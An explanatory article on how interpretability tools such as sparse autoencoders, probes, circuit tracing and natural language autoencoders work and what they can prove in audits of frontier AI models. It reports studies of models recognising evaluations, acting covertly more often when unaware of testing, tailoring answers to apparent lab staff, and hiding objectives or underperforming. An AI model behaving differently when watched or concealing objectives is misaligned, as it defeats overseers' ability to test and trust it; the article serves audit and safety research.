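# What Interpretability Tools Can and Cannot Show in an Audit of a Frontier AI Model

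## How sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and probes read a model

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network does between its input and its output. A large language model contains billions of numbers set automatically during training. The company that trained the model can look up every number, but its engineers generally do not know how the numbers produce the model's abilities. Researchers use interpretability tools to try to turn the numbers into statements that a person can check, such as that the model identified a text as French or selected a rhyme before writing the line.

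Auditors are interested in these tools because ordinary testing has gaps. An audit of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time, rests mainly on giving the model tasks and grading what it writes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, notes that such testing can miss a model deceiving its users, underperforming on purpose when its abilities are measured, or tailoring its answers to what the user already believes. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives an example from a simulated scenario in which Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and learns a secret it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, Claude did not blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning gave no sign that it suspected a test. But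 a tool that translates the model's internal numbers into English produced the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If the translation is right, Claude's good conduct here is weak evidence about its conduct outside a test. An auditor therefore needs to understand how the tool works to judge how far to trust the translation.

### What there is to read

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic's interpretability team, compares the residual stream to a shared memory. The model has a series of layers, and each one reads from the list and adds to it. At the first layer, the list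 encodes little more than which token is at that position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed table of weights, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine which token comes next.

Each layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention carries information from earlier positions to the current one. For example, when the model has to continue "The capital of France is", attention can bring information about "France" to the position of "is". The MLP works at each position separately and consists of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, applies a simple function that typically sets negative values to zero or close to it, multiplies the result by a fixed list of weights, and adds the product back into the stream. An "activation" is the list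 of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one piece of text, and every tool described below uses activations as its starting point.

### Why researchers stopped reading single neurons

Early work treated the neuron as the natural unit of meaning and looked for neurons that respond to a single concept, such as dogs or dates. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web server requests and Korean text. An auditor learns very little from seeing this neuron active. By 2023, polysemantic neurons had led much of the field to look for another unit.

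The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input or of the model's own state that the model represents internally, such as "this text is in French". If each feature had its own neuron, a layer with 512 neurons could hold only 512 features. But a feature can also be a direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons, and a space with many dimensions has room for a very large number of directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. When one feature is active, features with overlapping directions also appear slightly active, which is called interference. If most features are rare, overlapping ones are seldom active together, and interference does little harm.

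Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a network can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. They trained very small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were common, the network kept only the two most important, but when they were rare, it stored additional ones in overlapping directions. They knew the right answer because they had built the features themselves, and they wrote that it was very unclear what generalizes to real networks. Researchers still dispute whether superposition is a fact about large models or a convenient way of describing them.

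A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a small calculation. Take a network with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron responds to A alone, the model predicts perfectly on A and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it responds to both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. The researchers think this is why attempts to train models with cleaner neurons failed. They instead left the model as it was and trained a separate network to untangle its activations.

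### The sparse autoencoder

That separate network is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is called a latent, which keeps it apart from the features that the model really uses; a latent may or may not match one. Write x for the activation and f(x) for the list of strengths with which the latents are active. The SAE has an encoder, a decoder and a training loss:

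Encoder: f(x) = ReLU(V·(x − b) + c)

Decoder: x̂ = W·f(x) + b

Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

V and W are tables of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is the direction of one latent, so the decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's strength and adds the results. The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction x̂. The second term penalizes the latents' total strength, which pushes most latents to exactly zero. The researcher chooses λ, which sets how strong this penalty is. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of this kind on 8 billion activations from a layer with 512 neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents.

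A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose an activation has three numbers and the dictionary has four latents, with b and c set to zero. Let each row of V be the latent's direction divided by three. For the activation x = (2.1, 1.8, 2.1) the encoder computes:

| Latent (invented label) | Direction | Weighted sum | Strength after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (French text) | (1, 1, 1) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 (legal language) | (1, −1, −1) | −0.6 | 0 |
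| 3 (computer code) | (−1, 1, −1) | −0.8 | 0 |
| 4 (a question) | (−1, −1, 1) | −0.6 | 0 |

Only latent 1 is active, so the decoder returns 2 × (1, 1, 1) = (2, 2, 2). This differs from the activation by (0.1, −0.2, 0.1), a squared error of 0.06. The SAE does not explain this difference, which is called the reconstruction error.

A second description, with strengths of 2.1, 0.15, 0 and 0.15, rebuilds the same activation perfectly but uses three active latents instead of one. Which description has the lower loss depends on λ, which the analyst chooses. At λ = 0.2, the loss is 0.06 + 0.40 = 0.46 for the one-latent description and 0.48 for the exact one. At λ = 0.1, the losses are 0.26 and 0.24, so the exact description has the lower loss.

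The same dictionary also shows interference. A French legal text that contains latent 1 at strength 2 and latent 2 at strength 1 has the activation (3, 1, 1). The encoder returns strengths of about 1.67 and 0.33, so it finds the right two latents but badly underestimates the legal one. A method that searched through combinations of latents would find the exact strengths. Bricken and colleagues were wary of such methods because a strong enough search might recover features that the model itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder, by contrast, is only about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers. At around the same time, another team reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) that SAE latents scored higher on automated measures of interpretability than directions found by other methods.

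### Where the labels come from

An SAE's loss has no term for meaning, so training does not give latents labels such as "French text". Someone has to add each label afterwards by looking at the texts that activate the latent and naming what they share. When there are millions of latents, a language model does this. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens of text through the model under study and recorded where each latent was active. They then showed a second language model 40 short excerpts per latent, with the activating tokens marked, and asked it for a description. At their prices, a million labels would cost about $200. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a similar method, with ten documents that activate the latent and ten that do not, so that the labelling model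 also has examples of what the description should exclude.

To score a label, Paulo and colleagues gave it to a language model along with new excerpts and asked which of them would activate the latent. A good score means the label predicts when the latent is active, but the label may not describe how the latent affects the model's output. One latent in Google's Gemma 2 9B made the model produce words related to reputation, yet no simple description fitted the text that activated it. The choice of excerpts also affects the label. Labels written from the excerpts that activate a latent most strongly tend to be crisp but too narrow, while labels written from excerpts sampled across the whole range of activation can be too vague to be useful.

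Sharkey and colleagues cite a study of BERT, an older language model, in which human annotators inferred very different meanings for the same direction depending on which dataset the examples came from. They add that arbitrarily chosen directions often yield plausible labels too. A convincing label is therefore poor evidence that the latent is a real unit of the model's computation.

### Probes and circuit tracing

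A probe starts from the other end. The analyst decides what to look for and trains a small classifier to find it in the activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum with a threshold:

Report "present" if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b > 0

With weights of 0.5 on each of the three numbers and b = −2, the toy activation above gives 3 − 2 = 1, and the probe reports French. The weights are learned from labelled examples. To build a probe for deception, an auditor must collect transcripts in which the model deceives and others in which it does not, and needs some way to tell them apart. If most of the deceptive examples happen to be stories about spies, the probe may detect spies instead of deception. Activations have so many dimensions that such accidental patterns are easy to find, which is why Sharkey and colleagues call for tests on data unlike the training examples. Because a probe needs labels,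 it cannot find a concept that nobody thought to define, whereas an SAE might. However, a probe takes little compute, and the auditor knows which concept it was meant to detect.

SAEs and probes are applied to one activation at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for tracing the steps from prompt to answer. Researchers train a relative of the SAE to imitate the model's MLPs using sparse latents, then substitute it for the MLPs. They use this replacement model to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which latents influenced which others on a single prompt. In one example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph showed three main paths, each running from one of the name's last three words, through latents for outputting that word's first letter, to the answer. The method takes the attention patterns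 as given, so a graph can show what information moved between words but not why the model moved it. The graph also describes the replacement model, which may reach the same answer in a different way from the original.

### Tools that output text

Latents and graphs need a trained reader. Natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, replace the dictionary with ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them from two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the activation verbalizer, takes in an activation and writes a few short passages about it. The other, the activation reconstructor, sees only those passages and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

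‖h − AR(AV(h))‖²

where h is the original activation, AV(h) the verbalizer's text and AR the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and those that allow a closer reconstruction earn a higher reward.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. Gibberish would score perfectly if the reconstructor could decode it, and in some early runs the text became garbled while scores rose. The researchers prevented this with a warm start. They had another Claude model read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one, and they trained both modules on these summaries first. A penalty then kept the verbalizer close to the style it had learned. Reconstruction quality was measured as the share of variance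 explained, where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means a perfect copy. It was 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training.

The verbalizer's output contains invented details. Given a couplet about a man and a carrot, it quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme are more often right than claims about details, and that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. They therefore read the output for recurring themes and check what they find by other methods.

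Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem goes beyond occasional errors. Suppose a description links a state to apologetic vocabulary such as "sorry" and adds that the model has chosen to break bad news gently. The mention of apologetic vocabulary may be enough to reconstruct the state. The claim about the model's choice, which is the part an auditor cares about, could then be false without lowering the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that truth affects the score. Deleting a single true claim from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But false claims related to the text also mattered more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score depends on closeness in subject. The trends were noisy, and all the deleted claims concerned the input text, where anyone can check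 them. No one has run the same test on claims about the model's reasoning. On the present evidence, Šekrst and Geld seem to be right that a good reconstruction does not show that claims about reasoning are true.

The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, produces a ranked list of words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, on average across contexts. It estimates how a small change to an activation at a given layer would shift the model's present and later output, averages this effect over a thousand prompts, and applies the average to the activation being examined. The basic version covers only concepts that fit into a single token. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, which removes sources of noise from the average.

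### Presence, use and the whole mechanism

A finding from any of these tools can support claims of three strengths. The weakest is that some information is present in the model's activations. A stronger claim is that the model uses the information to produce its output. The strongest is that the analyst has found the whole mechanism, meaning everything in the model that matters for the behaviour.

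A model can represent information without using it. Suppose that the third number of a toy activation records whether the text is in French, and that the next layer reads only the sum of the first two. A probe on the third number will detect French without error, yet setting that number to zero changes nothing downstream. Any tool that only observes activations would miss this. The same problem affects audits of real models. A model trained on a great deal of fiction presumably has some representation of deception, which may be active whenever the model processes text about a liar. Sharkey and colleagues point out that features that recognise deception may be hard to tell apart from mechanisms that cause it. They still see a use for a detector that flags both, since it would catch the dangerous kind. Such a detector is reasonable for screening, but an alarm from it does not establish that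 the model is deceiving anyone.

Showing that a model uses information, rather than just contains it, requires intervening on its activations. Ablation removes a component from the activation, steering adds one, and patching swaps in a value from another run. If the output then changes as the hypothesis predicts, the component has a causal role. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used steering to test whether Claude Opus 4.6 plans a rhyme in advance. The model had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and at the line break the NLA text mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in that text to fit "mouse", turned both versions into activations with the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's residual stream at the line break. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The rhyme did not change when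 they replaced the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text, so the experiment provides only partial evidence for a plan at that position.

One objection is that the edit simply pushed the word "mouse" into the output. Another of their experiments partly answers this. A system prompt stated that even numbers earn a reward, the user asked for an odd number, and the model nearly always gave an even one. Editing the NLA text from "reward" to "penalty", and steering with the difference, made odd answers more common, although the edit did not change the numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the text captured the model's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influences the choice, but note that a stored copy of the instructions, or a leaning towards certain outputs, would respond to the steering in the same way. The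 setting was also fragile, and the effect of the system prompt did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface. The experiment supports a causal claim about the state, but calling that state a belief takes further argument.

Interventions can give misleading results. A large edit may put the model into a state that never arises in normal operation, so the resulting behaviour reveals little about the ordinary case. If ablating a component has no effect, that does not prove the component was unused, since models sometimes contain backup components that take over when another one fails.

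A successful intervention also doesn't establish the whole mechanism. Šekrst and Geld use as their benchmark an experiment by Jack Lindsey and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the latent for Texas and put in one for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step, but it does not rule out that a memorised link between Dallas and Austin also contributes. Researchers commonly judge claims about a whole mechanism by three criteria, which Sharkey and colleagues set out. The proposed set of components should reproduce the full model's behaviour (faithfulness), contain nothing superfluous (minimality), and leave out nothing that matters (completeness). Even a set that does well on average over a task can explain a single prompt poorly.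 Completeness is the hardest to establish, and an auditor needs something close to it to say that a model has no hidden objective, because that claim covers every part of the model, including the parts that no tool has described.

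## What audit proposals ask for, and what a certificate would have to show

Since 2024, researchers and evaluation organisations have published several proposals for giving outside auditors access to a model's internals. They differ on how deep the access should go, who should have it and what result would count as a pass. Some address the problem of models that recognise when they are being tested.

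### What auditors would inspect

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by what the auditor can access. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next token. White-box access covers the weights and activations, and lets the auditor train the model further. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, training data and the developer's own test results. When the paper was written, the publicly known external audits of leading models had been mainly black-box.

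They give several reasons why that is not enough. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter, and they have missed backdoors and prompts that get around a model's safeguards. An auditor who sees only outputs cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

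Interpretability tools need access to a model's weights or activations, so a black-box auditor cannot use them. Auditors can have this access without receiving a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors can run any analysis on the system but cannot copy its parameters, which addresses much of the concern about theft. They want auditors to disclose their access and methods, and want deeper access wherever the public needs closer scrutiny, but they do not propose a pass mark.

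*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) contains a more detailed list of demands. Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for deception, wrote this policy post with AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the model's unedited written reasoning, its activations, versions with fewer safety measures, and permission to fine-tune it. Some companies steer a model's activations during their own evaluations to suppress its suspicion of being tested, and Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. Its general standard is that outsiders should get whatever the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that they don't need it. Apollo is an outside evaluator itself, so it would benefit from such a rule.

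### Models that suspect a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests frontier models before their release. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). According to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

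A model can consider a possibility without believing it or acting on it. The 96% would also matter less if the model had the same thought as often in ordinary work, because the thought would then not help it tell tests from real use. An auditor has to know how much suspecting a test changes what the model does in order to interpret the result.

Apollo and OpenAI measured how much awareness of being tested changed the behaviour of o3, an older OpenAI model, by editing its written reasoning. When they removed remarks about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A test that o3 recognised would therefore have understated the rate of covert actions by almost half, but would still have revealed them. The experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary black-box access does not allow.

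Models may also adjust to the person they think is asking. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, a September 2026 article in *Scientific American*, Krywko describes an experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, that changed only the apparent identity of the user. Models gave more cautious answers to people they took for employees of AI labs. The effects were small on average, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models no longer show in their written reasoning that they have recognised the user. This omission is the main argument for looking at activations. Apollo also claims that a signal in the activations is harder to suppress through training than one in the output. That is plausible, but the post offers little direct evidence.

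### Assurance levels and current practice

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Access to the model | Example of a conclusion | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions, with written reasoning and output probabilities | Three weeks of testing gave no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Available already |
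| 2, moderate | Some internal access, samples of training logs, the option to remove safeguards | The auditors reproduced the company's own tests, and the company followed its release rule | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Full access to all models, with monitoring over several years | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | The same, plus checks on hardware and tamper-evident logs | The company is obeying limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

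They roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that levels 3 and 4 would cost several million dollars a year. A single organisation could carry out a level 1 audit, but level 3 calls for several accredited auditors paid by someone other than the audited company. The certificate would also lapse automatically when the company materially changed the system.

Interpretability has a small part in this scheme. At level 2, auditors use a model's internals to check whether it is deliberately underperforming on tests. At level 3, Brundage and colleagues call for "comprehensive interpretability research on models" but do not say which methods or results would be enough. The levels mainly rank how well an audit protects against errors and deception by the company. None of the four example conclusions concerns what a model might be hiding, and the uncertainties that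 remain at level 3 include unknown weaknesses in alignment techniques. A company could therefore reach a high level while its auditors remained unsure whether its model had a hidden objective.

Audit practice is changing quickly. In October 2026, the evaluation nonprofit METR published a review for which it had only the developer's own document. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could veto publication, although it redacted nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. The same month, Anthropic began giving a METR team access comparable to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). But the company acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody has settled what such evaluators should see or how they should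 report. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that placing auditors among a company's staff was a recipe for "cultural capture".

### Evidence that a fault is absent

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) consider both access and the kind of evidence an audit produces. They reviewed 21 governance instruments, including the EU AI Act and California's SB-53, and concluded that these increasingly presume proof of properties like the absence of hidden objectives. They checked only four of the 21 against the primary legal text, so their reading of the law is less secure than their technical argument. The technical argument is that a model that suppresses a hidden objective during tests leaves the same record as one that never had it, so more tests of the same kind cannot distinguish them. Seth and Sankarapu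 accept that behavioural tests can show that a model has some ability or put limits on its bias.

They propose a pilot in which the developer makes a claim of the form "the model reliably does X in context C", for example that it refuses detailed help with making bioweapons. Besides the usual refusal statistics, the developer supplies:

- a linear probe that predicts from the activations whether a prompt calls for the behaviour, with an AUROC of at least 0.95 (the AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one)
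- an intervention showing that refusals drop by at least 1.5 standard deviations when the developer disables particular components
- a comparison showing that the probe's direction or the circuit emerged during safety training and not before

An independent verifier then reruns the analyses in a secure computing environment that keeps the weights sealed, and publishes the outcome even if the results do not reproduce.

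The pilot has numerical pass marks, which the lists of access rights lack. However, it covers only claims that a verifier can decide on held-out examples, which excludes the claim that motivates the proposal, "this model has no hidden objective." A pass would be good evidence that the model has a refusal mechanism in a known place, but it would not show that nothing else in the model can override that mechanism.

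Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller interventions are feasible in secure environments for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but they describe full patching on models above 405 billion as aspirational. They also concede that a developer could train a model to pass the probe even though the structure it detects contributes nothing to the model's safety.

### Four claims in order of difficulty

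An auditor can most easily certify that a fault is present. If a model writes insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, anyone with access can enter the phrase and see the result. Even an unreliable interpretability tool is useful here, since it only has to suggest where to look. When the only evidence is in the activations, the finding itself needs checking. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) recommends running the method on random or scrambled networks to see whether it produces similar findings, trying it on a broad range of inputs, and intervening on the supposed cause.

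It is harder to certify that a detector has a measured error rate on a stated population, for instance that it catches 90% of deceptive answers in customer-service chats and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. An auditor can measure both rates with ordinary statistics, given enough examples with trustworthy labels. But the result holds only for that population, and the same detector may do much worse on a model that spends hours writing software.

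To certify that a fault is absent, the auditor has to know how often the method would have found the fault if it were there. Researchers estimate this by planting faults in models and counting how many other people find in blind audits. The estimate applies to accidental faults only if they are about as hard to find as planted ones, and nobody has a large collection of accidental faults to compare. The scope of the claim also matters, because ruling out one named backdoor is a smaller task than ruling out hidden objectives in general.

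The most demanding claim is that a model is safe in all conditions. Testing can only sample those conditions. With 100,000 possible tokens at each position, a 100-token prompt can take 10⁵⁰⁰ forms, and real use adds documents, tools and long conversations.

### The arithmetic of a clean result

Suppose that, before an audit, the auditor puts the chance of a hidden fault at 10%. The method raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models and catches a share c of the faulty ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a fault remains after the method finds nothing:

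P(fault | nothing found) = 0.10 × (1 − c) / [0.10 × (1 − c) + 0.90 × 0.95]

The formula is easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary models, of which 100 are faulty. If the method catches half of the faulty models, the other 50 pass, along with 855 of the 900 sound ones. A model that passes then has a 50 in 905 chance of being faulty, or about 5.5%. If the method catches 15% of the faulty models, 85 of them pass and the chance rises to 85 in 940, or about 9%.

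| Share of faults the method catches | Chance of a fault after a clean result | Chance of a fault after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 9.0% | 25% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 53% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 69% |

The weakest method in the table barely changes the auditor's opinion when it finds nothing. An alarm from the same method raises the chance from 10% to 25%, which is reason enough to investigate. A tool like this can be worth using in an audit and still be a poor basis for a certificate of absence.

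The auditor's starting estimate of the chance that the model has a hidden fault matters as much as the tool. If the auditor starts at 1% instead of 10%, a method that catches half of such faults and finds none leaves a chance of about 0.5%. But nobody has measured how often frontier models have hidden faults, so the starting estimate is a judgement. Two careful auditors could get the same results from the same tests and disagree about whether to sign the certificate.

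Combining methods helps if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the auditor adds a second method that also catches half the faults and has the same false alarm rate. If the two are independent, only 25 of the 100 faulty models pass both, and the chance of a fault after two clean results falls to about 3%. If the second method misses the same faults as the first, the chance stays close to 5.5%.

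Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers August of that year, relies on this sort of combination. The company concludes that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in its models and gives four supporting arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, its training processes, and its alignment assessment. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify the stronger wording only to the extent that they don't share a weakness. Evaluation awareness could be a shared weakness, since it might have made both current and earlier models look better than they were. Anthropic lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than it believes.

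### The arithmetic of repeated trials

Suppose a model passes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is just under 1%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. More generally, the rule of three says that if there are no failures in n trials, the rate is below about 3/n at the same confidence level. For a service that handles a million conversations a day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures daily. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

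The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one scenario are not independent, and test awareness can make the trials unlike real use. In the worst case, a model behaves well whenever it considers that it might be in a test. With AISI's 96% figure, about 288 of the 300 passes would then not be evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The other 12 would show only that its failure rate without that suspicion is below about 22%.

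The worst case is probably too pessimistic, since o3 still took covert actions while reasoning about being tested. There is little public evidence for Mythos 5.2. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of its automated audit transcripts. Anthropic published little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, an auditor cannot correct the failure rate for the difference between tests and use.

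Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors should sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. That would bring the trials closer to real use. Steinhardt objects that sampling real interactions does not let auditors anticipate new problems. His objection is strongest for rare and severe failures, which a company would want to know about before release.

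### Proofs built from explanations

A mathematical proof about a model's weights avoids the sampling problem because it covers every input in a stated range. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues built such proofs from explanations of how a model works. They studied very small transformers, with one layer of attention and no MLP, that read a short list of numbers and output the largest.

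The direct way to prove such a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible list. With 64 possible numbers and four places, there are about 16.8 million lists, and each further place multiplies the total by 64. An explanation of how the model works can shorten the proof. In this case, the model gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies that number to the output. A proof can therefore cover many lists at once by establishing from the weights that larger numbers receive more attention by some minimum margin, that the copying works, and that the rest of the computation cannot add enough noise to change the answer. The proof must use the worst possible value for anything the explanation leaves out.

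The method also strictly tests the explanation, because if the explanation leaves out something important, the worst-case terms grow and the proof guarantees a much lower accuracy than the model really has. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on models from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. They identified small errors without any pattern as the main obstacle to scaling. Because a proof has to add up the worst cases of these errors rather than let them cancel out, the total can leave little or no guarantee.

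The method later helped resolve a disagreement. Lan and colleagues recount that two peer-reviewed studies reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism in the same type of small network, and that a third study then found both partly right. In the third study, Wilson Wu and colleagues examined networks with one hidden layer that had learned how rearrangements of five objects combine. They turned their explanation into a proof that ran about three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. The earlier studies' explanations gave no useful guarantee.

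Frontier models are much larger than these networks, and the properties an auditor would want to prove are also harder to define. Finding the largest number and combining rearrangements each have one right answer for every input, so "accuracy" has an exact meaning for those tasks. "Has no hidden objective" has no agreed formal definition, and "safe in all conditions" is even less well defined. An auditor who wanted a proof would first have to replace such phrases with a narrower claim, such as that the model never produces a certain output for any input up to a certain length.

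## Measurements of coverage: how much of a model the tools account for

Every explanation of a large model leaves something out, and an auditor who finds nothing wrong needs to know how much. Researchers who train SAEs measure coverage in three main ways. They check how closely the SAE rebuilds the model's activations, how well the model predicts text when it runs on the rebuilt activations, and how many of the concepts the model clearly knows have a corresponding latent. An SAE can do very well on one measure and badly on another.

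### Variance explained

The most common figure is the share of variance explained:

Variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − m‖²)

Here x is the activation, x̂ the SAE's reconstruction and m the average activation.

A high score can still leave a large error because the formula squares the errors. An SAE that explains 65% of the variance leaves 35% of the squared length unexplained, so the error vector is about 59% (√0.35) as long as the centred activation (the activation minus the average). At 90%, the error is still 32% as long. The natural language autoencoders described earlier explain 60% to 80% of the variance, which leaves errors 63% to 45% as long.

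The score can also be high because a single direction in the activations holds most of the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that one direction holds between 91% and 93% of the variance in five of the twelve layers of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. A tool that reproduced only this direction would score above 90% in those layers. In untrained copies of the model, the largest direction holds only about 4% or 5%, and in the trained model its share falls to about 6% after the final step that rescales the activations. A variance figure therefore means little unless the researcher also states the layer and how they scaled the activations.

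### Loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation

A model's loss is low when it gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. To test an SAE, researchers run the model with the reconstruction in place of the real activation and see how much the loss rises. Many report the result as loss recovered:

Loss recovered = (L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the intact model, L_SAE is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and L₀ is its loss when the whole activation is set to zero. Suppose these losses are 2.0, 2.18 and 12.0. The SAE then recovers 9.82 (12.0 − 2.18) of a possible 10 (12.0 − 2.0), or 98.2% of the loss.

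In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, over 40 billion tokens. The SAE scored 98.2% on this measure, but they warned against relying on the score, because setting the residual stream to zero damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. They preferred to estimate how much compute it would take to train a model to the same loss as the one with the SAE in place. With the SAE, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

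The two figures describe the same SAE. Loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so a small rise in loss can cancel out much of the training. This matters in an audit because the abilities that set a frontier model apart from its predecessors may depend on that small difference in loss.

### Concepts without a latent

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. Each of the three SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance at the model's middle layer, with fewer than 300 latents active per token on average. Many latents were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

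| Latents in the SAE | Share dead | Live latents | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | about 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million | 11 |

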